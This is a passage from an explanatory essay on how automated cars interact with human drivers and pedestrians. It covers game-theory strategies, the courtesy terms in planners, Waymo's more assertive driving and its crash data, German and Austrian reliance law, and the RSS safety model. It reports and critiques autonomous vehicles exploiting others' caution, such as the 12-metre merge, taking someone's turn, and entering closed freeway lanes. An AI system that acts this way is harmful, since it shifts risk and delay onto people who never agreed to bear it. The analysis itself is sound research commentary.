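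The researchers gave each agent one of three characters. Cooperative agents aimed to help the human, selfish ones looked after themselves, and fair ones balanced both interests with a slight preference for their own. Students cooperated with fair agents about as much as with other people. They cooperated about half a standard deviation less with the cooperative agents and about one standard deviation less with the selfish ones. The main results were the same whether or not students knew their partner was a machine.

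All three types of agent readily agreed with students to cooperate. The cooperative agents kept their word, the selfish ones often broke it, and the fair ones broke it occasionally, mainly to avoid risk or an unequal result. Students cooperated most with agents that occasionally broke promises, but this is only a correlation and does not show that a machine should lie now and then. A simpler explanation is that people cooperate when they expect others to do so. Students who played with fair agents thought that most other students would cooperate with them too. Those who played with cooperative agents were split over whether others would return the kindness or exploit it.

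### From the laboratory to the street

A driver who cuts in front of an automated car faces a different choice from a player in these games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting earns a player more whatever the other player does. On the road, going is disastrous if the other vehicle goes too, so even a completely selfish driver will hold back unless the car seems certain to stop. In the comparison of Japan and the United States, the AI's points also benefited nobody, whereas an automated car often has passengers. Karpus and colleagues cite research in which people shared more with a computer when they knew its earnings went to a person.

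Some evidence from driving agrees with the results of the games. In the New York simulator study, participants went first far more often when the car always yielded than when it never did. Karpus and colleagues also cite a study in which people in China rated mistreating automated vehicles as more acceptable than mistreating human drivers. But neither study shows what people do on real roads.

Rahmani, Calvert and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections*, looked for such behaviour in real traffic. In recordings from Waymo and Lyft automated cars, they found about 2,600 conflicts at junctions with a stop sign on every approach. For each conflict, they measured the gap between the first vehicle leaving the conflict point and the second arriving, and calculated the hardest braking the second vehicle would have needed to stop before that point. The averages for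 vehicles whose paths crossed were as follows.

| | Two human drivers | Automated car first, human second | Human first, automated car second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap, Waymo recordings | 4.1 s | 3.8 s | 5.3 s |
| Gap, Lyft recordings | 4.7 s | 3.9 s | 7.4 s |
| Braking needed, Waymo recordings | 0.53 m/s² | 0.69 m/s² | 0.39 m/s² |
| Braking needed, Lyft recordings | 0.61 m/s² | 0.88 m/s² | 0.65 m/s² |

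When going second, the automated cars, especially Lyft's, left much longer gaps than human drivers did. Rahmani and colleagues also concluded that human drivers "bullied" Lyft's cars more than Waymo's, because Lyft's had to brake harder after a human went first. The figures support this only weakly, since Lyft's cars had to brake about as hard as human drivers did in the same recordings, and the braking needed was gentle, at less than 1 metre per second squared.

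Drivers who went through the junction after an automated car braked hardest. The researchers suggest that these drivers were unsure whether the car was yielding, and so slowed late. If so, misunderstanding is a bigger problem at these junctions than bullying. The recordings date from 2024 or earlier and can't show what anyone intended. A driver who goes first may be exploiting the car's caution, or may have grown tired of waiting for it to move.

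Drivers also differ in how they respond to self-driving cars. Rahmani and colleagues describe a Dutch experiment, using a car that only appeared to drive itself, which found that people might exploit self-driving cars by merging abruptly in front of them. Other researchers doubted this and argued that drivers' reactions depend on how much they trust the technology. Another study found that aggressive drivers were the most likely to take advantage.

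### Bully and Godfather

Computer scientists compared firm and accommodating strategies long before robotaxis existed. Littman and Stone (2001), in *Implicit Negotiation in Repeated Games*, studied programs that play the same game many times against a learner. The learner treats its opponent's behaviour as fixed and gradually finds the best response to it. They tested two strategies that exploit such a learner, one by holding firm and the other by making threats.

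Their slides, from AT&T Labs-Research, give these payoffs for a version of chicken. The program's payoff comes first.

| | Learner yields | Learner goes |
|---|---|---|
| Program yields | 3, 3 | 1.5, 3.5 |
| Program goes | 3.5, 1.5 | 1, 1 |

A program that always yields will end up scoring 1.5 per round against a learner, because the learner learns that going scores 3.5 and yielding scores 3. A stubborn strategy called Bully makes whichever move scores highest once the other side has adapted to it, which in chicken means always going. Bully averaged 3.4 against learners, which gave way, but two Bullies would both keep going and score only 1 each.

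The other strategy, Godfather, offers a deal in which both yield. It keeps to the deal as long as the learner does, but if the learner goes, Godfather goes in the next round. A learner that breaks the deal gets 3.5 once, then at most 1.5 while Godfather punishes it. That averages at most 2.5, less than the 3 it would get by yielding throughout. Godfather averaged 2.8 to 2.9 against learners, and two Godfathers can settle on 3 each. It earns slightly less than Bully against players who give way, but far more than Bully when each plays a copy of itself.

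In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Godfather strategy averaged 2.9 against a learner that remembered the previous round, but only 1.4 against one that didn't. A threat works only on someone who can connect the punishment with what they did. For a threat to work on the road, people would have to learn how a whole fleet behaves, from their own encounters or from other people's.

The punishment would also have to be much safer than Godfather's. In the programs' game, a player facing someone who goes loses only half a point by going too, but on the road, both going means a crash. A car could instead be firm while it still has room to stop. For example, it could take its turn promptly at a four-way stop, or keep moving past someone on the kerb who has no priority and brake only if they step out. That would make pushing in less rewarding for people who are unsure what the car will do, but it wouldn't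 deter a pedestrian who knows the car will brake in the end.

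## When does influencing other road users become exploiting them?

A car that drives firmly enough to discourage people from pushing in front of it can also push in front of them. The better a planner predicts people's reactions, the more chances it finds to save time by making someone brake. Sun and colleagues warned of this in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*. Older planners kept out of everyone's way, so their purely selfish objectives hardly mattered. Planners that count on people's responses, like the one from 2016, began to cut people off because nothing in their objectives discouraged it.

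Influencing people isn't wrong in itself. The 2016 planner's car backed up at a junction to get the other driver to go first, which benefited that driver. Exploitation here means gaining by counting on another's caution or goodwill, and leaving them worse off than the shared rule would.

### Four tests on one merge

In the 12-metre merge described earlier, an automated car pulls out in front of a faster driver, who will hit it unless they brake.

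One test of exploitation is whether the other person ends up worse off. Suppose that once both cars are travelling at the same speed, whoever is behind follows at a distance of one second. A human driver who has to drop back to that distance behind an automated car loses a little over a second compared with having the lane to themselves, and the automated car would lose about the same by going second. Merging ahead therefore wastes no time overall, but it shifts the delay from the car to the driver, who also has to brake and bears the risk of a crash. Whether this counts as harm depends on the comparison. Almost any car that merges ahead leaves the driver slightly worse off than an empty lane would, but the automated car may do no harm compared with a pushy human in the same place.

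Another test is whether the shared rule gave the car priority. Under California's rules it didn't, so the car took a turn that belonged to the driver. When two queues take turns to merge, a car that goes on its turn takes nothing from anyone. But the rule is sometimes unclear, as it was when Google's car met the bus. Priority also doesn't settle how much warning people are owed, because a car with priority that pulls out at the last moment can still force someone to brake hard.

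A third test is whether the car gains only because the other person fears a crash. If drivers knew the car would harmlessly drop back when they held their speed, some would still make room, out of kindness or because they thought it was the car's turn. Those who yield only to avoid a collision would not. At 12 metres neither kind of driver has a chance to refuse, so the car gets the same result from both. Used alone, though, this test condemns too much. Drivers on a main road also benefit because people in side roads don't want to be hit, and nobody calls that exploitation.

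The last test is whether the behaviour would still work if everyone adopted it. If all drivers went whenever they expected the other to brake, two of them would eventually meet and both go. The Bully strategy has the same weakness, since it does well only against those who give way. However, the result of this test depends on how one describes the behaviour. An engineer could describe the 12-metre merge as "cars on the ramp go first", which would work as a universal rule. A fairer description would be based on what the software responds to. If it would pull out wherever it expected the other driver to brake, its rule is "go when the other will brake".

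The tests give different results for gentler versions of the same merge.

| | Pulls out 30 m ahead | Indicates and waits for a gap | Pulls out 12 m ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the driver worse off than in an empty lane? | Slightly; the car ends up only 14 m in front | Slightly, if they choose to slow down | Yes; they have to brake |
| Did the rule give the car priority? | No, but the driver can hold speed | No, so it waits for an offer | No |
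| Does the car need the driver to fear a crash? | No | No | Yes |
| Would it work if everyone did it? | Yes | Yes, while enough drivers still make room | No |

The 12-metre merge fails all four tests, but many real cases fail only some. The most useful tests to combine are priority and fear. A car exploits another road user if it goes when they have priority and succeeds only because they would rather brake than crash. A plan that counts on the braking is enough, even without any ill will in the software.

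### Putting a price on inconvenience

Sun and colleagues tried to build restraint into the planner itself. Their car chooses the plan with the lowest total cost

C = C_self + λ × C_court.

C_self covers the car's own safety, comfort and progress. C_court is the courtesy term, a penalty for the extra cost that the car's behaviour imposes on another person:

C_court = max{0, C_H − C_alt}.

C_H is the person's cost if the car carries out its plan and the person responds as well as they can. The baseline, C_alt, is what their cost would have been in some alternative situation. The weight λ ≥ 0 sets how much the effect on the person counts in the car's planning.

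Suppose the car's penalty is 2 points for merging ahead of a driver and 5 for waiting. The driver's penalty is 1 if nobody disturbs them and 4 if they have to brake, so merging ahead adds 3 points to it. If the car weights that increase by λ, merging ahead has a total penalty of 2 + 3λ, compared with 5 for waiting. The car merges ahead if λ is less than 1 and waits if it is more.

Raising λ produced the larger gaps in the simulated lane changes described earlier. If the other driver was going fast enough, the courteous car pulled in behind them rather than in front. At a left turn, the selfish car turned at once and made an oncoming driver brake, while the courteous car waited in the middle of the junction until the driver had passed.

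Courtesy to one person can inconvenience another. In one simulation, the car had to use the oncoming lane to get past an obstacle while another vehicle waited behind the car. With a high enough λ, the car backed up to block that vehicle and keep it out of the oncoming driver's way. Sun and colleagues called this collaborative, though possibly impractical on real roads. The courtesy term covered only the oncoming driver, so the car wasn't penalized for holding up the vehicle behind. They acknowledge that the problem of being courteous to many people at once remains unsolved.

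### How the baseline decides who goes first

The formula leaves open what a person's cost should be compared with. Sun and colleagues tried three baselines:

- the car is absent, and the person drives as they like
- the car is wholly helpful, and does whatever is best for the person
- the car carries on as it was, for instance at a steady speed, and the person works around it.

For an ordinary lane change, all three give the same result, because a car that is absent, helpful or staying in its own lane doesn't disturb the driver in the next lane.

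The baselines give different results when a person wants to turn right at a junction and the automated car is coming straight on from their left. If the baseline is an absent or wholly helpful car, the person could turn immediately, so making them wait counts as an inconvenience. In the simulation, the courteous car slowed down to let them go. If the baseline is a car that carries on as before, the person would have had to wait anyway, so the automated car incurs no penalty for going first. With this baseline, an equally courteous car did go first.

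Suppose the person loses 1 point by turning immediately and 4 by waiting, while the car loses 2 points more by letting them go than by going first. If the baseline is the car being absent or wholly helpful, going first adds a penalty of 3λ, so the car yields whenever λ is more than two-thirds. If the baseline is the car carrying on, it never yields, however large λ is, because making the person wait leaves them no worse off than the baseline and the formula gives no reward for leaving them better off.

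If the baseline is a wholly helpful car, the person's cost can never be lower than C_alt, so the cut-off at zero never applies. Subtracting the same C_alt from every plan doesn't change which plan has the lowest cost, so the car chooses as it would if engineers had added λ times the person's whole cost. Sun and colleagues rejected that simpler method because it would penalise the car for costs it hadn't caused and might make it too cautious. With this baseline, their own formula would make the car just as cautious.

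The simpler method is close to social value orientation, an idea from psychology that describes how much weight people give to others' interests. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues applied it to driving in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles* (2019). It represents a driver's attitude as an angle φ and scores each outcome as

cos φ × (own reward) + sin φ × (other person's reward).

At 0 degrees, drivers care only about themselves. At 45 degrees they give both rewards equal weight, and at 90 degrees they care only about the other person. Dividing the score by cos φ shows that the other person's reward has a relative weight of tan φ, which has the same role as λ. In the right-turn example, the car would yield at any angle above about 34 degrees, where tan φ is two-thirds. This method doesn't require choosing a baseline, but it can't represent whose turn it is, so a driver with priority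 and a driver who is pushing in get the same consideration if their rewards are the same.

Neither method directly accounts for right of way. If the person turning right faces a yield sign, the baseline in which the car carries on happens to match the law. At a junction where drivers must yield to traffic from the right, like the unsigned one in Belgium, the person has priority, and the other two baselines match the law. Engineers could instead calculate what the person's cost would have been if the car had followed the shared rule. This baseline would fit the working sense of exploitation better, but the software would need the rule, including any local habit that contradicts the written one.

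Using the car's own recent behaviour as the baseline also creates a loophole. The simulated car replanned every tenth of a second, and each time the baseline was to continue what it had just been doing. Once a car has started to nose into a lane, nosing in further becomes the baseline, so it can take the space in small steps with very little penalty for each one.

### Are human drivers courteous?

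Sun and colleagues tested whether people drive as though they had a courtesy term, using 153 recorded lane changes on Interstate 80 near Emeryville, California. They fitted two models of what drivers cared about to 100 of the lane changes. One included only selfish considerations, such as speed, comfort and distance from other cars, and the other added courtesy. They then used each model to plan the remaining 53 lane changes. The model with courtesy produced paths that were closer to the real ones and left more room for the driver behind.

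But people may leave that room for selfish reasons. A larger gap also protects the driver changing lanes from being hit from behind, and the selfish model may have represented that danger poorly. Sun and colleagues caution that what people do isn't necessarily what a car should aim for.

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Socially-Compatible Behavior Design of Autonomous Vehicles with Verification on Real Human Data*, looked for courtesy in 219 encounters at three roundabouts, two in the United States and one in Germany. In each, one driver was entering and another was already going round. They measured courtesy by how little a driver changed what the other would otherwise have done, with a score of

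e^(−D),

where D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. If a driver has no effect on the other, D is zero and the score is 1. If the other driver would have held speed with a probability of 90 per cent, but the first driver's approach cuts this to 10 per cent, D is about 1.76 and the score falls to 0.17.

The software then estimated from each driver's movements how far they were pursuing courtesy, self-interest, or confidence, which here means making the other driver's reaction easy to predict. At the American roundabout with stop signs, courtesy was the main motive of entering drivers 49 per cent of the time. Drivers already in the roundabout had priority, yet their main motive was courtesy 43 per cent of the time and self-interest 46 per cent.

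This suggests that people consider others even when the law doesn't require it, but the measure can't separate courtesy from some other motives. An entering driver who stops at a stop sign may just be obeying it. Drivers in the roundabout scored as courteous when they left quickly, because this made room sooner, but a driver in a hurry would also leave quickly.

Courtesy was the main motive of entering drivers 14 per cent of the time at the German roundabout and 31 per cent of the time at an American one, both of which had yield signs. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to culture, but each figure comes from about 25 encounters at a single roundabout.

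In their simulations, a courteous car that was already ahead sped up to get out of the other driver's way. On average, the first car cleared the conflict point after 4.4 seconds when the entering car was courteous, 4.6 when it was selfish and 5.2 when it cared only about predictability. The courteous car also kept the greatest distance. Going promptly can evidently be considerate, though real encounters would be less tidy because the simulated driver knew the car's plan exactly.

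### Waymo's "confidently assertive" cars

Waymo made a similar argument when it changed how its robotaxis drive. SFist (2025) reported in June that the cars in San Francisco had begun to behave more like human drivers. For example, they started rolling at a crossing when a pedestrian had nearly cleared the road, instead of waiting until the road was clear. William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco who had been documenting the cars, saw them become more anticipatory and assertive in general.

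The change was much more widely known by December, when *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) quoted Chris Ludwick, a Waymo product director, as saying the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". He said this was necessary to expand in a city as busy as San Francisco, and that overly passive cars disrupt traffic. One regular passenger had avoided taking Waymos downtown after being stuck for several minutes behind a double-parked car. The cars now cross a double yellow line to get round a stopped delivery truck, as human drivers do.

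David Margines, another product director, said that Waymo had expected a trade-off between obeying every traffic law and getting passengers to their destinations in reasonable time, but hadn't found one. Highways News' *Driverless taxis “beginning to react like humans” in San Francisco* quotes him as saying, "Being an assertive driver means that you’re more predictable." SFist reported Waymo's claim that driving more like humans had made its cars safer, but had not seen the data.

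The predictability argument has some support, since the car that never yielded in the New York simulator study made people hesitate less than the car that always yielded. But a car that always pushes in is also predictable, so you can't tell from its predictability whether it is taking its own turn or someone else's.

Some of the new behaviour is easy to defend on this ground. In NPR's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025), Bindley recalled that when a Waymo and another car reached a four-way stop together, the Waymo would always let the other go. Now, if the Waymo gets there first, it is more likely to go first. The first car to arrive has the right of way, so other drivers lose only a courtesy that the rule never required. The change may even help them, since they no longer have to work out whether a stopped Waymo is waiting for them.

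Other cases are harder to defend. At a four-way stop with several lanes, Bindley watched a Waymo set off alongside the car next to it instead of waiting its turn. Anyone whose turn was next had to wait for two cars instead of one. If Bindley read the situation correctly, the Waymo took someone else's turn and relied on them not being willing to drive into it. The delay was probably a few seconds, and the neighbouring car may already have been blocking the way, so the harm was small. But the same behaviour across a large fleet would delay other drivers far more in total.

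The rolling start behind a pedestrian falls somewhere in between. The car gains only a second or so, and the person is already out of its path. But the car counts on them to keep walking, and one man who had just passed the front of a Waymo told Bindley that he was "taken off guard" when it accelerated. At walking pace the car could still stop if someone turned back, so this is much less dangerous than the 12-metre merge. Still, a car that starts moving early can make a pedestrian feel pressure to hurry.

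### Breaking the rules is a separate problem

Much of the criticism of assertive robotaxis is about breaking traffic laws, which doesn't necessarily involve relying on others to yield. In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo that had made an illegal U-turn, but they couldn't issue a ticket because state law didn't yet allow them to cite a car without a driver. If the road was clear, the Waymo didn't rely on anyone to yield, whereas a car making a legal left turn in front of oncoming traffic could rely on several people to do so.

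The most serious official action against Waymo since then also concerned something else. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways from 11 November 2026. The DMV cited the cars' repeated entry into active construction zones and described two recent incidents. On 5 November, three Waymos drove into a closed section of Highway 101 near Burlingame. The next day, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, a Waymo tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing all traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer had to swerve in front of it.

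Waymo then suspended freeway rides in all its markets. This was the second suspension that year in California, where it had paused them in May over construction zones. On 20 November it issued a recall covering closed freeway lanes and junctions where people direct traffic by hand. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan attributes these failures to the social side of driving, such as understanding what a police officer wants.

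The car on Interstate 280 failed to give way, and an officer had to accommodate it. But nothing in these accounts indicates that it had predicted the officer would move aside. It may not have recognized that the police were closing the road. The ban is good evidence that Waymo's cars handled these situations badly, but we can infer little from it about how they treat drivers at an ordinary merge.

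Tesla lets the person in the car partly decide how assertively the car drives. By late 2025, its Full Self-Driving software offered a choice of driving styles, from a slow one called Sloth to one called Mad Max, which drives faster and changes lanes more often. This resembles letting passengers choose λ in the courtesy formula. The person who saves time decides how much to inconvenience others, and the driver who has to brake has no say. Human drivers make the same choice, but they have to carry out each manoeuvre themselves and see how people react, whereas someone using the software can choose a setting once and forget about it.

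Recent complaints about Tesla's software, like many of those about Waymo, concern traffic rules. In October 2026, NHTSA was reviewing a petition claiming that Tesla's robotaxis, a fleet of about 1,000 vehicles, were speeding in active school zones (Lambert, 2026, *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*). A month earlier, a Belgian road-safety group had found that Full Self-Driving exceeded the limit in most of the 30 km/h zones it tested around Brussels and tried to pass cyclists where passing was illegal (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Tesla Full Self-Driving repeatedly exceeded speed limits, attempted prohibited cyclist passes*).

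These are safety problems even if nobody has to make room. They can also make it more dangerous to rely on others to give way, because a faster car gives people less time to see it and respond. But to find out whether a Mad Max setting exploits other drivers, researchers would have to record how often it makes them brake and whose turn it was to go.

### Fewer injuries, but an uncounted cost

Waymo's strongest defence is its safety record. Over about 271 million driverless miles up to the end of June 2026, Waymo reports 95 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. These figures include every such crash, whoever was at fault. It also reports 82 per cent fewer crashes causing any injury, a difference of 841 crashes.

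Independent evidence is also favourable, but the data predate the reported change in driving style. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group funded by insurers, found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The study covered about 50 million miles in four cities from 2021 to 2024. Waymo did worse than human drivers only in Austin, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026).

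The insurer Swiss Re found 92 per cent fewer injury claims over 25.3 million miles, and Waymo's analysis of 56.7 million miles found 96 per cent fewer injury crashes at intersections, where disputes over who goes first are common. Waymo had passed both mileage totals before June 2025, so neither result measures the safety of the more assertive cars.

Waymo's own running totals are more useful for that. EVMagz gives them for June 2025, when reports of the new style first appeared, and Quartz (2026) gives them for March 2026.

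| Miles driven up to | Total | Fewer serious-injury crashes | Fewer airbag crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 96 million | 91% | 79% |
| March 2026 | over 220 million | 94% | 82% |
| June 2026 | 271 million | 95% | 82% |

About 175 million of the 271 million miles came after June 2025. The fleet had 79 per cent fewer airbag crashes than human drivers would have had over the first 96 million miles, and 82 per cent fewer over the full distance. If the human crash rate used for comparison stayed the same, the fleet must have had about 84 per cent fewer over the last 175 million miles. The same calculation for serious injuries gives about 97 per cent fewer. The cars therefore don't seem to have become more dangerous as they became more assertive.

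This calculation is rough, because Waymo drove more in some cities than others over time and may have adjusted its comparison rates. The serious-injury figures are also based on very few crashes. Waymo's percentages imply about three in 271 million miles, where human drivers would have had about 58. The totals also don't isolate the effect of assertiveness, because Waymo updated its software many times during that year, and better sensing or braking could have hidden any extra risk from pushing into gaps. The comparison rates are for surface streets, so they are of little use for judging freeway merges.

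Federal rules require companies to report collisions, so the totals also leave out people who had to brake sharply for a robotaxi but avoided a crash. When a car exploits people successfully, they usually make room in time, so the crash rate can be low even if there is a good deal of exploitation.

But the same gap in the data also hides the harm caused by timid driving. The Verge Today (2026) describes a Waymo that blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin in March 2026, and notes that such delays rarely appear in the federal data. Counting only the drivers who braked for an assertive car would make hesitation look harmless.

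A fair comparison would count both kinds of burden for each version of the software. In *Robotaxi hooligans*, Sellers similarly argues that insurers need to know how often incidents happen under each version, because an update can change a whole fleet's behaviour in the middle of a policy. Researchers can measure other road users' braking from the recordings that automated cars already make. Rahmani and colleagues did this with Waymo recordings from before the change, and repeating the measurement on newer ones would show whether assertive cars are making people brake harder.

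## What do law and safety standards let a driver assume about others?

A driver passing a side road at 50 km/h counts on the drivers waiting there not to pull out. Traffic law allows this because drivers would make little progress if they had to slow down for every car that might pull out. But the law also limits what drivers may assume, and engineers have to express those limits as numbers before an automated car can use them.

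### The principle of reliance

In Germany, a road user who follows the rules may expect others not to endanger traffic by breaking them, unless there are visible signs to the contrary. German courts call this basic rule the *Vertrauensgrundsatz*, or principle of reliance. The Federal Court of Justice (BGH), Germany's highest civil court, restated it in *Schadensersatz nach unfallbedingter Kollision eines Fahrzeugs mit Fußgänger* (2023).

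This lets people rely on others to do their duty, which is different from relying on a favour. A driver on a main road may assume that someone at a yield sign will wait, but a driver on a motorway slip road can't assume that anyone will make room, because traffic already on the motorway has priority. Under Section 11 of Germany's road traffic regulations, a driver may rely on someone else giving up priority only if the two have reached an understanding. A wave might be enough, but a prediction isn't, so the 12-metre merge described earlier would break this rule however accurate the software was.

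The same section requires drivers who have priority to give it up when the traffic situation makes this necessary. The BGH's 2023 case shows how early that duty can begin. At about 11 p.m. on 7 June 2014, a pedestrian crossed a two-lane bridge, 12.5 metres wide, from a driver's left. The car hit and seriously injured the pedestrian in the far lane. The pedestrian, who should have let the car pass, claimed only half of the damages.

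The lower court decided that the driver had no reason to react until the pedestrian crossed the centre line, by which time it was too late to stop. The BGH ruled that this applied the principle too broadly. Drivers needn't expect an adult who has stopped in the middle of the road to set off again. But this pedestrian was running, probably at 12 to 18 km/h, and had given no sign of having seen the car, so the driver had to allow for the pedestrian to keep going. The BGH sent the case back without finding the driver liable, as the lower court had left open whether an oncoming van had blocked the driver's view.

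At those speeds, the pedestrian would have taken 1.25 to 1.9 seconds to get from the kerb to the middle of the road. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers 17 to 26 metres in that time. With one second to react and hard braking at 7 metres per second squared, it needs about 28 metres to stop. So whether the driver could have avoided a crash like this can depend on whether they had to react when the pedestrian stepped onto the road or only when the pedestrian reached the centre line. A court applying the same reasoning to the crash in Tempe might ask whether the stopped traffic beside the Uber was already a reason to slow down.

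Drivers may assume much less about children. DGUV's *Erhöhte Sorgfaltspflicht des PKW-Fahrers gegenüber Kindern bei Gefahrenzeichen* reports a 1993 BGH ruling that drivers who pass a road sign warning of children must expect a child to run out at any time of day, be ready to brake, and slow down if necessary. Austria's Supreme Court, the OGH (1970), ruled that nobody may rely on children to follow the rules, and that 40 km/h was too fast for passing children walking at the edge of the road. The OGH (1980) allowed an exception if the circumstances reliably show that a child will behave properly.

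In 1994, the OGH noted that drivers lose the right to rely on a child's behaviour only if they could have seen the child, or if something such as a nearby school suggested that children might be around. An automated car therefore has to recognise whether a pedestrian is a child, as well as where they are heading. If its software can't tell a child from a short adult, the safe choice is to assume the pedestrian is a child.

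### Turning reasonable care into a formula

In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, who all worked at the self-driving technology company Mobileye, tried to express this kind of legal judgement as mathematics. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), is an interpretation of the duty of care, the legal duty to take reasonable care not to harm others. They argued that driving would be impossible if people had to prepare for the worst that everyone around them could do, so drivers make reasonable assumptions about each other, which RSS expresses as numbers.

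They wanted a proof because test driving can't easily show that a car is safe enough. Their target was one death per billion hours of driving, a thousandth of their figure for human drivers. Demonstrating this on the road would take about 30 billion miles, and any change to the software would mean starting again. Waymo's 271 million driverless miles are less than 1 per cent of that distance.

RSS starts from five rules:

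1. Don't hit the car in front.
2. Don't cut in recklessly.
3. Right of way is given, not taken.
4. Be careful where you can't see far.
5. Avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another.

Under the third rule, a car with priority still can't drive into someone who has failed to yield. The first rule leads to a formula for the smallest safe gap between two cars travelling in the same direction:

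d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)²/2b − v_f²/2B.

Here vᵣ is the speed of the rear car and v_f the speed of the front car. The rear driver takes time ρ to respond, may accelerate at up to a during that time, and then brakes at b or harder. The front car brakes no harder than B. The first two terms give the distance the rear car travels before it starts to brake, the third gives its braking distance, and the last subtracts the front car's braking distance. If the result is negative, the safe gap is zero.

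Suppose a car merges at 10 metres per second ahead of a driver travelling at 15. The driver takes one second to respond, might accelerate at 2 metres per second squared during that second, and then brakes at 4. The merging car might brake at 8. The safe gap is

15 + 1 + 17²/8 − 10²/16 = 15 + 1 + 36.125 − 6.25 = 45.875,

or about 45.9 metres.

Even with this gap, the driver behind has to slow down, because the cars would collide after about nine seconds if both held their speeds. If the merging car stays at 10 metres per second, a driver who takes a second to react can avoid a collision by slowing at only 0.3 metres per second squared. The driver has to brake at 4 metres per second squared, which is firm but well short of an emergency stop, only if the merging car brakes as hard as it can straight after pulling in.

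The answer changes a good deal with the assumptions.

| Assumption about the driver behind | Safe gap |
|---|---|
| Responds in 1 second, then brakes at 4 m/s² | 45.9 m |
| Responds in 2 seconds, then brakes at 4 m/s² | 72.9 m |
| Responds in 1 second, then brakes at 3 m/s² | 57.9 m |
| Responds in 1 second, then brakes at 6 m/s² | 33.8 m |

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of numbers trades safety against usefulness. If a car assumed that the one in front could stop instantly, it would have to leave its full stopping distance between them, and traffic couldn't flow normally. They want regulators to set the values, which would in effect define what drivers may assume about each other.

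### What the proof covers

The proof for a single lane works step by step. The cars can't collide while the gap between them is safe. When the gap becomes unsafe, the car behind must, once its response time is up, brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. If it has stopped, it stays stopped until the gap is safe. The same argument applies each time the gap becomes unsafe, so the car behind never hits the car in front.

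On a road with several lanes, two cars can collide only if they are too close both lengthwise and sideways. Who has to act depends on which distance became unsafe last. If a car drifts towards another alongside it, the sideways distance became unsafe last, so the drifting car has to stop drifting. If a car catches up with another in the same lane, the lengthwise distance became unsafe last, so the car behind has to brake. If everyone responds this way, and nobody brakes or accelerates harder than assumed, there are no collisions.

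Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also cover the case where someone doesn't respond properly. The other car must then look for an evasive manoeuvre, assuming that the offender will carry on as before, and take it if it can do so without breaking its duties to anyone else. This resembles the legal duty to avoid a crash even when one has priority, but it starts later. In RSS, the duty begins once the distances are unsafe and the other party has failed to respond, whereas the BGH expected the driver on the bridge to adjust as soon as the pedestrian's behaviour gave cause for doubt.

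### Objections to RSS

The proof shows only that a car won't cause a crash, so the car could still be in one. As *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) points out, the proof assumes that other vehicles also act responsibly. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reply that nothing could do better, because a car in the middle lane of a busy motorway can't stop the cars around it from driving into it, and could avoid such situations only by staying in the car park. This is a fair answer for a single car. But a passenger hurt in a crash gains little from knowing that someone else caused it, so regulators also need to know how often people break the model's assumptions.

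The formula can also forbid harmless merges. In the 30-metre merge described earlier, the driver behind never had to brake, but with the same assumptions as above, the RSS gap at 20 and 28 metres per second is 116.5 metres. The formula allows for the merging car suddenly braking hard, regardless of its planned motion. This protects the driver behind if, for example, the merging car has to stop for an obstacle, but few human drivers would wait for a gap that long in heavy traffic.

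Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues rejected the idea that being careful means never affecting anyone else, because a car that followed it would block traffic. *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety* (2020) treats this point as a sixth rule, under which a driver changing lanes shouldn't wait forever for a perfect gap. For junctions and merges, RSS adjusts its definitions to account for which route has priority. A car without priority should still be able to enter a junction if a car with priority can stop in time.

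That makes the entry safe, but it doesn't give the car the right of way. Under the assumptions used above, a driver at 15 metres per second could stop within about 52 metres. If a car pulled out of a side road 55 metres ahead and then stalled, the driver could avoid it by braking to a standstill. German law is stricter, allowing drivers who have to yield to go only if they will neither endanger nor significantly hinder anyone with the right of way. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) describes RSS as permitting assertive driving while forbidding aggressive driving, but a safe gap alone can't distinguish the two if aggressive driving includes taking someone else's right of way.

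*A Negotiation-based Right-of-way Assignment Strategy to Ensure Traffic Safety and Efficiency* (2019) objects that RSS doesn't explain what right of way is or when it passes from one car to another. It suggests that where no specific rule applies, most drivers give a contested space to whoever can occupy it sooner and more easily. RSS can use a route's legal priority, but this won't always match what people do. At the unsigned Belgian junction, drivers on the quieter road lost their legal priority in 40 per cent of encounters. The third rule should stop a car from crashing into someone who ignores its priority, but the car could still wait a long time.

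In *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic*, Naumann, Lauer and Stiller (2018) found a similar gap in the planning method that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proposed alongside RSS. That method corrects its predictions by replanning very frequently. This can fix small errors in another car's expected speed, but if the planner is wrong about who will go first, the whole plan is wrong. Naumann and colleagues accept RSS as a sensible definition of safety. Their own planner assumes that others will cooperate, checks whether they do, and keeps a safe fallback.

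### What is reasonably foreseeable?

In 2022 the engineering association IEEE published a standard, IEEE 2846, on the assumptions that safety models such as RSS make about other road users. For common situations, such as driving behind or alongside another vehicle, it lists the kinds of reasonably foreseeable behaviour that a model must at least consider. These include how fast others may travel, how hard they may brake or accelerate, and how long they may take to respond.

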